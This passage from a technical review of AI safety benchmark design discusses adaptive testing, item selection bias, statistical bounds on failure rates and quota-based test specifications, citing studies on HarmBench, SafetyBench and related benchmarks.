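Adaptive selection helps most when the test is very short. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The adaptive estimates had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full scores, at 1–3% of the cost of running the full benchmarks.

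The advantage fell to 4–21% with 25 items. With 50, random sets matched or beat the adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks, much as they catch up with fixed tests. Fifty items are also a sixth of HarmBench, so a random set of that size already includes a sizable share of the items that determine the full score.

The adaptive test's advantage lasted longer on the composite of all eight benchmarks, with over-refusal reversed, though this composite mostly measures readiness to refuse. With 25 items, the adaptive test's error was 22% below that of a random set, which needed about 55 items to reach the same error. Beyond 100 items, there was no clear difference.

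The next table adds the adaptive test to the fixed and random sets that Spagliardi and colleagues compared. The table uses the test length at which the adaptive test first reached a rank correlation of 0.90, except for SafetyBench, where it never reached 0.90.

| Benchmark | Items given | Adaptive | Greedy fixed test | Random, ranked by pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
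| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, the adaptive test used six items in place of 5,694, but a fixed test of six items did nearly as well. Across the six benchmarks, the adaptive test's lead over the greedy fixed test was between 0 and 0.05, and comparing them at the lengths where the adaptive test reached 0.90 slightly favors the adaptive test. Most of the gain over random sets therefore seems to come from choosing informative items, and much less from choosing them separately for each model.

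Spagliardi and colleagues found no gain from adaptive selection on HarmBench, and suggest that the benchmark is easy to shorten by any method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did find a gain on HarmBench, using ten items. The results are compatible because the first study measured rankings and the second measured errors in the score, and the studies used different models and numbers of prompts.

Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Random sets reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with more than 3,000. The adaptive test did better at very short lengths, reaching about 0.71 with 19 items, compared with 0.46 for random sets. The problem seems to be in how it selects items rather than in using the fitted curves for scoring, because random sets reached 0.97 with either pass rate or θ as the score. With only 19 models to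 calibrate 11,435 items, many of the items that looked most informative were probably less informative than estimated.

Both studies simulated their adaptive tests by looking up responses they had already collected. A live test would be less repeatable. On TruthfulQA, the typical endpoint's score changed on a quarter of the items between runs, so two live tests of the same model would soon use different items.

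### What the capability studies add

Adaptive testing scores models by θ and chooses items for each model. Hofmann and colleagues measured the effects of these two changes separately. They tested 61 to 94 pretraining checkpoints of each of six language models on six capability benchmarks. The first measure in the table is how far a model's estimated rank on one benchmark was from its rank on a related one. The second is how much its score fluctuated between checkpoints. Lower is better for both.

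| Measure | Items | Random, pass rate | Random, θ | Adaptive, θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between ranks | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Distance between ranks | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, choosing them adaptively made almost no difference to the ranks but still halved the fluctuation. Adaptive tests are especially useful for checkpoints because a model's ability changes so much during training that no short fixed set suits every stage. Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item MMLU test, compared with 0.75 in a random set. Nobody has yet published a similar experiment on safety scores during training.

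ATLAS applies adaptive testing with far more calibration data. Li and colleagues fitted three-parameter curves for five benchmarks, using responses from more than 3,000 models on each. They report needing up to 90% fewer items, but the comparison with 100 random items is more informative.

| Benchmark | Items, ATLAS | Error in θ, ATLAS | Error in θ, 100 random items | Error in pass rate, ATLAS | Error in pass rate, 100 random items |
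|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

ATLAS needed 30–59% fewer items than random selection to estimate the pass rate with about the same accuracy. This reduction is useful but much smaller than 90%.

Zheng and colleagues report that their adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full item bank. This is hard to reconcile with their standard errors of about 0.3, because more than half of the neighbouring pairs in the full ranking were within 0.05 of each other in estimated ability. They also report a correlation of 0.988 between adaptive and full-bank ability estimates, which is more believable. It is high partly because the models ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters to the strongest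 proprietary systems.

All these comparisons mainly measure how well a short test reproduces a longer one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) set the harder goal of predicting how a model will do on tasks that the short test doesn't draw from. Their dataset, WILD, contains the responses of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks, mostly in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They combined a multidimensional item response model with a rule that picks the item expected to reduce prediction error most. After 16 items, the average error on 112 unseen tasks was below 7 percentage points, and after 128 items it was below 6.

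Adaptive selection beat choosing all the items in advance except at the largest test sizes. For sets chosen in advance, a plain regression from item responses to task scores overtook the item response model at 1,024 items. For predicting only the rest of a single benchmark, the ordinary 2PL with adaptive selection did about as well as the multidimensional version, with errors of 5.4 and 5.5 points after 16 items.

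Some items in WILD use 60 times as many tokens as others, so Krumdick and colleagues also divided each item's expected benefit by its average token count. Getting the error down to 7 points then took 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000. Just picking the items that use the fewest tokens worked much worse. The same adjustment would be valuable for agent tests, where each item uses many tokens.

Safety evaluators could use WILD's criterion too, since a short test that predicted behaviour on unseen kinds of harmful request would be more useful than one that only reproduced HarmBench scores. Both safety studies evaluated their short tests against the benchmarks the items came from.

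### Adaptive or fixed

Adaptive tests depend more heavily on the item estimates than fixed tests do. In a fixed test, every model gets the same items, so a wrong difficulty estimate for one item shifts all the scores similarly and has little effect on the ranking. In an adaptive test, the error affects only the models that got the item, so it can change the ranking. Strong and weak models may share hardly any items, and then comparing them depends entirely on the estimated difficulties.

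Pass rates also stop being comparable between models. A model at θ = 1 will pass about half of its items if their difficulties are near 1, and so will a model at θ = −1 if its items have difficulties near −1. Their pass rates would suggest that the two models are equally safe. The evaluator therefore has to report θ or convert it into an expected score on the full pool, and in both cases the reader has to trust the fitted curves.

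An adaptive result is harder to explain in public because different models may answer different items. With a fixed test, an evaluator can say that one model complied with 6 of 25 harmful requests and another with 2 of the same 25. A developer who disputes the result can rerun those 25 prompts. To allow a similar check of an adaptive test, the evaluator would have to publish the item parameters, the software settings and the sequence of items and scores for each model.

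A fixed test is also easier to run, because the evaluator can send all the prompts at once. In an adaptive test, the evaluator has to wait for each response and score it before choosing the next item, which is slow if a person is the judge or if each item is an agent task lasting hours. Multistage testing, a compromise used in tests for people, gives a block of items at a time and uses the results to choose the next block.

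When a fixed set is reused, developers who know what is in it can tune a model to pass it. Adaptive tests spread their items more widely. In ATLAS, two models' tests shared only 11–23% of their items, partly because each item was drawn at random from the five most informative. Without some such rule, a few highly informative items would appear in many of the tests.

Spagliardi and colleagues recommend adaptive tests when efficiency and accurate ranking matter most, and fixed tests when comparability and simplicity matter most. In their results, a good fixed test is only slightly less accurate, so it seems the better default for results that will be published or used to compare companies' models. Adaptive testing makes more sense for internal testing at a laboratory that evaluates many checkpoints of very different ability, or when items are so expensive that running even ten fewer matters.

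## Items to keep even though they do not separate models

Fixed and adaptive tests both skip items that every calibration model passes, because such items can't help rank the models. But an evaluator deciding whether one model is safe enough to release may need those items. If every current model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, that request doesn't separate them, but a future model that answers it would be a serious problem.

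### Ranking models and judging one model

Psychometricians call a test norm-referenced if it compares test-takers with one another, as a leaderboard does. A criterion-referenced test instead compares each test-taker with a fixed standard, such as a rule that a model may be released only if it complies with fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

A test can rank models well and still be nearly useless for finding a particular model's weaknesses. Using six AIR-Bench items chosen by their greedy rule, Spagliardi and colleagues ranked held-out models much as the full benchmark did, but those items leave at least 308 of the benchmark's 314 risk categories untested. This hardly affects the ranking if models that do badly in some categories tend to do badly in the others, but it matters a great deal if one model has a weakness in a single category, because the six items probably don't test that category.

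School testing has the same problem. ASCD's *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), an article for teachers, explains that test developers usually drop questions that 80% or more of students answer correctly, because these do little to spread out scores. Teachers stress the most important content, so the better they teach it, the less likely it is to appear on the test. Similarly, if AI developers succeed in training models to refuse the most dangerous requests, choosing items by how well they separate models will remove those requests from safety tests.

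*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing items with zero discrimination from later versions of a benchmark. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but a safety evaluator should first look at what each item tests. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, objects to judging items by the sample that happened to take them. By that reasoning, a refusal item is useful if some model an evaluator might plausibly test would fail it, even if no calibration model did.

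Ranking models can take more prompts than ruling out a given harm rate for one model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% for a single model takes only 299 prompts, if the model fails none of them. Tests of 25 items can rank models well only because many of the models differ by much more than half a percentage point.

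### Items with the same result for every model

Items that every model fails also drop out of the fit, although they may reveal a danger that all the models share. Suppose every model complies with the same 40 harmful requests in a pool of 400. A model that handles 342 of the other 360 safely has a safety score of 95% without the shared failures and 85.5% with them. Since every model fails the same 40 items, the ranking is the same either way, and a check based on rank correlation would not detect the omission.

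When every model fails an item, someone has to read it before drawing conclusions, because the item may be flawed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a red-team prompt set that labels as harmful a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Every model might "fail" that item by giving a reasonable answer. Items that turn out to be sound belong on a list of known shared failures, and the evaluator can rerun them on each new model.

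An item can also show no failures because each model was asked only once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that about 5.5% of responses were failures even at temperature zero, and that estimates of a model's failure probability rose from near zero as the number of samples grew. If a model fails a particular request 5% of the time, a single response misses the problem 95% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes 59 independent responses.

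*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an item's highest possible correlation with the total score falls as its pass rate moves away from 50%. If only a few models fail an item, a low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the item is poor.

### How much a clean result rules out

If a model fails a share p of all the requests in a pool, its chance of passing n randomly drawn ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

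p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random items, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

If a model fails none of n items, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report an operation with no complications so far. With 25 items, a single failure raises the limit from 11% to about 18%.

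A model can show no failures in a long test and still fail many times in use. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 responses per model typically contain no failure, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of it. For 2,000 responses, that limit is 0.15%, or 1,500 failures in a million such requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a test can miss failures just because users send far more requests than evaluators do, even if the requests are of the same kind.

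The formula also assumes the items are independent, but benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, and a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the rest. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 items provide as much information as about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the clustering for formal reports.

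Evaluators also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. That implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

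Judge errors also change the limit. If the judge recognises only half of all harmful responses, a clean result on 300 items puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 2% rather than 1%.

These limits do not apply to items chosen for how well they separate models, because those items are not a random sample. Suppose all the calibration models pass the same 600 items in a pool of 1,000, and an evaluator picks 25 discriminating items from the other 400. If a new model fails 150 of the 600 and no other items, it passes all 25 chosen items. The formula would put its failure rate below 11%, but the true rate is 15%. A random sample of 25 would include at least one failure about 98% of the time. For a model that fails the same items as the calibration models, the chosen items may instead overestimate the failure rate, since they are all items that some models fail.

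Weighting can correct an uneven selection if the selection was partly random. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, describes methods that are more likely to select informative items and then weight each result by the inverse of the item's probability of selection. An item with a 50% chance of selection counts as two items, and one with a 1% chance counts as 100. Weighting cannot make up for the absence of items that had no chance of selection, such as the 600 in the example.

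Even a random sample of a benchmark's items supports claims only about that benchmark. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with that of 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical wording scores 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

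### The attenuation paradox

Choosing items that agree strongly with one another can make a test worse, even as a ranking tool. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. She argued that, beyond a certain level, raising a test's reliability (the consistency of its scores) no longer raises its validity (here, how closely the scores follow the trait the test is meant to measure). This is a paradox because random error weakens, or attenuates, a test's correlation with other measures, so one would expect more reliability to bring more validity.

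An extreme case shows the cause most clearly. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) quotes the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker's observation that if a test's items correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one item passes them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. Tucker's *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items* works through numerical examples for items with identical curves. The table shows a similar calculation for 25 items with difficulty b = 0 and models with normally distributed abilities.

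| Discrimination a of every item | Correlation between two items | Reliability | Correlation between score and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Vertical step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Reliability rises throughout the table, but the correlation with ability peaks at around a = 2 and then falls. With very steep items, the score shows little more than whether a model's ability is above or below zero.

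Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation is the wrong measure here because the relation between score and ability is curved. With a suitable measure, the paradox remains but covers a smaller range, and Lord thought people often exaggerated how much it occurs in real tests. Spreading items over different difficulties also reduces it. Lord regarded how well a test supports a specified decision as more basic than any overall validity figure. If the decision is whether a model's ability is above zero, the steepest items in the table are ideal.

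In safety tests, the loss of coverage probably matters more than this loss of precision. If most of a pool consists of fraud requests, the fitted ability will mostly reflect how models handle fraud, and fraud items will tend to have the highest discrimination. Selecting them makes the test more consistent but narrower. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* warns that a high average correlation between items can hide the fact that they measure several traits, and can lead to redundant items. It adds that an item with a low correlation may be valid but different from the rest.

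### A test specification with quotas

Test developers protect coverage by deciding what a test must contain before they select any items. The Stanford chapter defines a red-team test specification as a document with four parts: a taxonomy of attacks, a minimum number of items per category, targets for difficulty, and a scoring rubric. For a safety test that also uses discrimination, the procedure could run as follows:

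1. List the harm categories and severity levels that the test must cover. Each combination is a cell.
2. Set a quota for each cell according to how much the harm matters, before looking at any discrimination values.
3. Assign every item in the pool to a cell, and write new items where a cell has too few.
4. Set aside a must-pass block of severe requests that no acceptable model should answer, including those that every calibration model refuses.
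5. Fill each quota with the most informative of the remaining items in that cell.
6. Draw a separate random sample for any claim about the overall failure rate.
7. Report the must-pass results separately from the ability estimate.

The quotas in step 5 reduce precision somewhat. Suppose a pool has ten items, all with difficulty b = 0. The four fraud items have discriminations of 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8, the three self-harm items have 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2, and the three chemical-weapons items have 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The evaluator can keep six.

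| | No quota | At least one per category | Two per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud items | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Self-harm items | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chemical-weapons items | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Information at θ = 0 | 6.00 | 5.61 | 4.60 |
| Standard error | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

Without a quota, the test has no items on chemical weapons. Requiring one item per category raises the standard error by 3%, and requiring two raises it by 14%. Adding the two unused fraud items to the balanced test would bring the standard error below 0.41 again, so full balance requires about two extra items in this example.

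Neither safety study measured on real data how much is lost by setting quotas by type of harm. The nearest evidence comes from the quartile variant of the greedy rule, which sets quotas by difficulty. Compared with the plain greedy rule, this variant lowered the rank correlation by at most 0.06 on any benchmark, and raised it from 0.82 to 0.91 on SafetyBench. Forcing some variety may protect a test against badly estimated items.

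Even with quotas, a short test has too few items per category to support claims about each one. A model that passes five random items from a category could still have a failure rate of 45% there. One item for each AIR-Bench category would take 314 items, so a short test has to group categories and rotate which ones it samples.

An evaluator can check that the items in the must-pass block can detect a problem by running them on a deliberately unsafe model, such as one with its safety training removed. If that model passes too, a pass by the new model means little. The evaluator should also run each item several times, with the same number of attempts for every model. The Stanford chapter cites an experiment in which Llama 2 7B Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of harmful prompts when researchers asked each one 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak.

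A person should confirm each apparent failure, because even if the judge wrongly fails only 1% of safe responses, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm across 100 safe responses.

A must-pass block of practical size cannot rule out very rare harms, because ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. Kaur argues that evaluators should then look for methods that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply. In one of Kaur's examples, an expert attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.05%. The campaign success rates are hypothetical, and evaluators would have to measure them on reference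 models. Each campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt builds on the answers to earlier ones.

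## Why the best-looking items look better than they are

Most items in a short test come from the top of a list sorted by estimated discrimination (a), or by something that depends on it, such as Fisher information. Each estimate reflects both the item's true discrimination and luck, because a few calibration models may happen to pass or fail the item in an order that matches their ability. Good luck raises an item's rank, so the items at the top have, on average, had more good luck than bad. That luck doesn't carry over when other models from the same population answer them, so their estimated discrimination falls on average.

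Psychometricians call this capitalisation on chance. *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2012), by Olea, Barrada and colleagues, explains that it also happens without item response theory. If a test developer keeps the items with the highest item–test correlations, the test may be less reliable the next time people take it.

### Choosing 25 items from 400 equally good ones

In the extreme case, the differences between items are entirely luck. Suppose a pool has 400 items, all with a true correlation of 0.3 with ability, and an evaluator estimates those correlations from 30 models. The typical sampling error of a correlation is roughly

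SE = (1 − ρ²) / √(M − 1)

where ρ is the true correlation and M is the number of models. Here it is 0.91/√29, or about 0.17. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of the items will have an estimate below 0.13 or above 0.47, although all 400 are equally good.

The evaluator keeps the 25 items with the highest estimates, which are the top 6.25%. The average of the top 6.25% of a normal distribution is 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so these items appear to have an average correlation of 0.3 + 1.97 × 0.17, or about 0.63. On 30 new models, their average returns to 0.3. With 192 models, the sampling error falls from 0.17 to about 0.066, and the chosen items appear to average 0.43, which is still too high by 0.13.

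The normal approximation exaggerates slightly because a correlation cannot exceed 1, so its errors are lopsided. Fisher's transformation, the standard correction, gives about 0.60 and 0.42. Both calculations assume that errors on different items are independent and that the evaluator knows each model's ability exactly.

Real items do differ, so choosing among them can help. The next table adds a second pool, whose true correlations have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The figures are averages for the 25 chosen items.

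| Pool | Calibration models | Apparent correlation | Correlation on new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items equal | 30 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| All items equal | 192 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Items differ | 30 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Items differ | 192 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

With perfect estimates, the best 25 items in the second pool would average 0.50. Choosing items using estimates from 30 models therefore gives about half of the possible improvement over a random set, and using 192 models gives more than 80%. But the 30-model estimates make the improvement look nearly four times as large as it is.

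Luck also inflates the apparent average more when the pool is larger. With 30 models, the best-looking 25 items would have an apparent average of 0.51 if chosen from 100 equal items, and 0.63 if chosen from 400. A larger pool usually contains more good items too, but the evaluator needs more calibration models to find them.

### How much discrimination the top items keep

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect on two safety benchmarks. They randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and compared it with the same items' discrimination in the second. The table shows how much of their discrimination remained, averaged over ten random splits.

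| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, these items lost more than 60% of their apparent discrimination. Part of that loss comes from items that happened to split the first half of the models perfectly, which gave them extremely high discrimination estimates. Each half had at most 96 models, so estimates from the full cohort should hold up somewhat better.

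The percentages with priors are encouraging but probably overstate how well the method works. A prior pulls the estimates in both halves towards the same central value, which raises retention even if the ranking of the items is no more reliable. A strong enough prior would give every item nearly the same a, and retention would approach 100% even though the ranking was meaningless. A more informative measure would be how much of their lead over the average item the top items keep. If the average item has a = 1.2 and the top 25 fall from 2.5 to 1.8, they keep 72% of their discrimination but only 46% of their lead.

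Related models can also make retention look too high. A random split puts some of the cohort's many Qwen models in each half. If an item happens to separate the Qwen models from the rest, it will do so in both halves, and this will look like real discrimination. Keeping each family of models in one half would make the test stricter.

### The SafetyBench failure

The clearest case of chosen items doing worse than random ones on a safety benchmark is SafetyBench in the study by Spagliardi and colleagues, who had only 19 calibration models for its 11,435 items. The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark on the held-out models.

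| Rule | 68 items | Over 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Greedy | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Total information | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Greedy within difficulty quartiles | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Anchor Points, adapted | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| DISCO, adapted | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Random, ranked by pass rate | 0.70 | 0.97 |

One possible explanation is that there were too few calibration models, although Spagliardi and colleagues did not test this. With only 19 models, about 35 of the 11,435 items would show a correlation above 0.6 by chance, even if no item had anything to do with ability. The results for the longer tests also fit this explanation. The three rules with the most freedom to pick items with a high fitted a did worst, while the quartile variant, which has to spread its choices over different difficulties, did better.

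Two other results fit this explanation less well. WMDP had as few models as SafetyBench, but the adaptive test stayed slightly ahead of random sets (0.92 against 0.91 at 234 items). WMDP's pool is a ninth the size of SafetyBench's, so fewer items would look good by luck, but that may not explain the whole difference. On SafetyBench itself, the adaptive test clearly beat random sets when both had only 19 items, even though luck should have hurt it most when it chose so few of the 11,435 items.

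Luck alone also shouldn't make a chosen set worse than a random one. In the 400-item example, the lucky items were as good as any others once new models answered them. If chosen items do worse than random ones, they probably differ from the rest of the pool in some systematic way. SafetyBench covers seven categories of safety question, and a scale fitted to 19 models could easily reflect mainly one or two of them. The items with the highest discrimination would then come mostly from those categories, and adding more such items would do little to reproduce a ranking based on all seven.

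Two checks on existing data could help settle this. One is to count how many of the chosen items come from each category. The other is to repeat the AIR-Bench analysis with only 19 of its 72 calibration models. If the adaptive test then did worse than random sets on AIR-Bench too, too few calibration models would be the likely cause.

### The same effect inside adaptive tests

An adaptive test picks the item that looks best at each step, so it has many chances to pick one that looks good by chance. Van der Linden and Glas (2001), in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, treat this as a case of the general statistical problem of choosing the best subset from a large set of variables. Any method for doing so is likely to favour variables whose errors happen to make them look better.

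The same two researchers had simulated the effect a year earlier, varying how many people they used to calibrate the items. As Olea and colleagues recount, the adaptive tests used items calibrated on fewer people more often, because smaller samples produce larger errors, which make more items look exceptional. When the simulated tests drew 20 items from a pool of 1,200, or 60 for every item used, the average error in the ability estimates was higher than with smaller pools. The ratio was about 950 to one when Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models with six AIR-Bench items.

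Olea and colleagues simulated pools of 197 and 788 items, based on an English grammar test, and calibrated them on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 simulated people. With 500 people, the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.99 with the true ones, but the estimated discriminations at only about 0.73. With the larger pool, more than 90% of the items that the adaptive test gave to people at some middling ability levels had overestimated discriminations. When items were chosen at random, the share was about half, as expected when estimation error doesn't affect which items are chosen.

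The main harm was that the tests reported too much precision. With 500 people, the adaptive test's reported information was about 30% too high over a wide range of abilities, and close to 40% too high at one level. When information is 40% too high, the standard error is about 15% too small, so a reported error of 0.30 would really be about 0.35. With 1,000 people, the reported information was 12% to 24% too high. The ability estimates were affected much less. In the middle of the ability range, their typical error was about the same for both sample sizes, and the adaptive test was still more accurate than the random one.

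This is fairly reassuring for tests of people, but the smallest of these samples is more than twice as large as the cohort in either safety study, and Olea and colleagues expect the problem to grow as samples shrink. The medical test used by Zheng and colleagues was calibrated on tens of thousands of students, so luck can have had little effect on the estimates, but values calibrated on students may not hold for language models.

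Even small estimation errors matter when the differences between items are small. In *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019) describe a simulated pool of 100 copies of one item with discrimination a = 1.4, so the estimates of a differed only through error. The standard error of a was 0.05, yet the estimated information of a test made of the ten items that looked best was 20% too high.

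### Prompts that people kept because one model failed them

Red-teamers often write prompts against one model and keep the ones that work. This selects prompts using a sample of one model, and it puts that model at a disadvantage whenever someone later uses the prompts to compare models.

Suppose models X and Y each fail 200 of 1,000 candidate prompts, with 100 failures in common. The two models are equally safe on the full set. If red-teamers work with X, they keep the 200 prompts that X failed. X fails all of these and Y fails half, so Y looks much safer. If they work with Y instead, X looks much safer.

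The best evidence comes from older language-processing systems. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four datasets with an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this on the rest. The model that supplies the representations is called the adversary. Phang and colleagues filtered the datasets with each of 18 adversaries, then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

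Filtering made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The order of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Part of this was probably noise, since the scores were so close after filtering that a few items could change a model's rank. But filtering was also consistently biased against the adversary. All but the weakest models dropped several places on the set filtered with their own representations, and none rose.

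There is less evidence on prompts that people wrote to fool a particular model, because few such datasets exist and only two of the 18 models were ones people had tried to fool, but it supports the same conclusion. People wrote the items in the second and third rounds of ANLI to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models did no better than guessing on these items, and RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse than guessing.

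Filtering also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer, especially when the adversaries were stronger. Some of these items are hard, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong label. A safety evaluator could expect something similar from prompts that a strong model "failed", because some of them will be borderline requests and the judge will have scored others incorrectly.

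Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure how difficult the items are. They also suggest filtering with several models at once, which would spread the disadvantage among them but take more computation and still favour disputed items. For red-team prompts, the easiest precaution is to record which model each prompt was written against. An evaluator can then leave out a model's own prompts when comparing it with others, or take equal numbers of prompts from each target. Prompts written against one model are still useful for checking whether a later version of it has the same weakness.

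### Selecting and estimating on different models

The simplest protection is to choose the items with one group of models and estimate their discrimination with another. Luck in the first group then doesn't affect the estimates from the second. According to Olea and colleagues, Willse tried a version of this for adaptive tests in a 2002 dissertation, calibrating each item pool twice and using one set of values to pick items and the other to score the test.

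Using separate groups of models to choose the items and to evaluate them makes each group smaller. In the pool where items differ, choosing with 15 models instead of 30 lowers the true average correlation of the chosen items from 0.40 to about 0.37. The other 15 models then give a noisy estimate with no upward bias. Splitting the models seems worthwhile if the evaluator plans to publish the item parameters or rely on the reported standard error. If the only aim is to rank models well, it may be better to choose the items with all the models and check the procedure by cross-validation.

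### Repeating the selection in every fold

Cross-validation divides the models into groups, or folds, and tests the method on each fold after fitting it to the others. A common mistake is to choose the items once, using all the models, and then cross-validate only the formula that predicts full scores from short-test results. The held-out models have already influenced the choice of items, so the results will look too good.

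To avoid this, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure for each fold:

1. Set aside the held-out models, keeping near-copies of a model in the same fold.
2. Fit the item curves to the remaining models.
3. Choose the items.
4. Fit the formula that converts short-test results into full scores.
5. Score the held-out models and compare the results with their full scores.

Both safety studies repeated the fitting and item selection for every random split of their models, so their held-out results are much better evidence than the fitted discrimination values.

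Each fold produces a different set of items, so the average over folds describes the selection procedure rather than any one set. The evaluator normally builds the final test using all the models, and that test should do about as well as the average or slightly better.

If an evaluator tries seven selection rules at several test lengths and reports the combination with the best held-out result, that combination will have won partly by luck, just like a top-ranked item. Nested cross-validation deals with this by splitting the calibration models again within each fold. The evaluator uses the inner splits to pick a rule, then tests only that rule, once, on the outer held-out models. Twenty-nine models are hardly enough for both sets of splits, so it is safer to choose one rule in advance.

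### Shrinking the estimates

An evaluator can also correct an estimate for the luck it probably contains, by moving it towards the average of the pool:

corrected estimate = average + r × (estimate − average)

Here r is the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences between items. In the 30-model example, the estimates have a variance of 0.0386, of which sampling error accounts for 0.0286. Real differences account for the remaining 0.01, so r is about 0.26. The chosen items' apparent average of 0.69 becomes 0.3 + 0.26 × 0.39, or 0.40, which matches their average on new models. The priors in a 2PL fit shrink estimates of a in much the same way.

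If every item has the same r, shrinking makes the estimates more realistic but leaves their order unchanged. Shrinking improves the choice of items only when some are measured less precisely than others. For example, by estimate alone, an item with a = 2.5 and a standard error of 1.0 ranks above one with a = 2.0 and a standard error of 0.3. Subtracting one standard error from each gives 1.5 and 1.7, which reverses the order.

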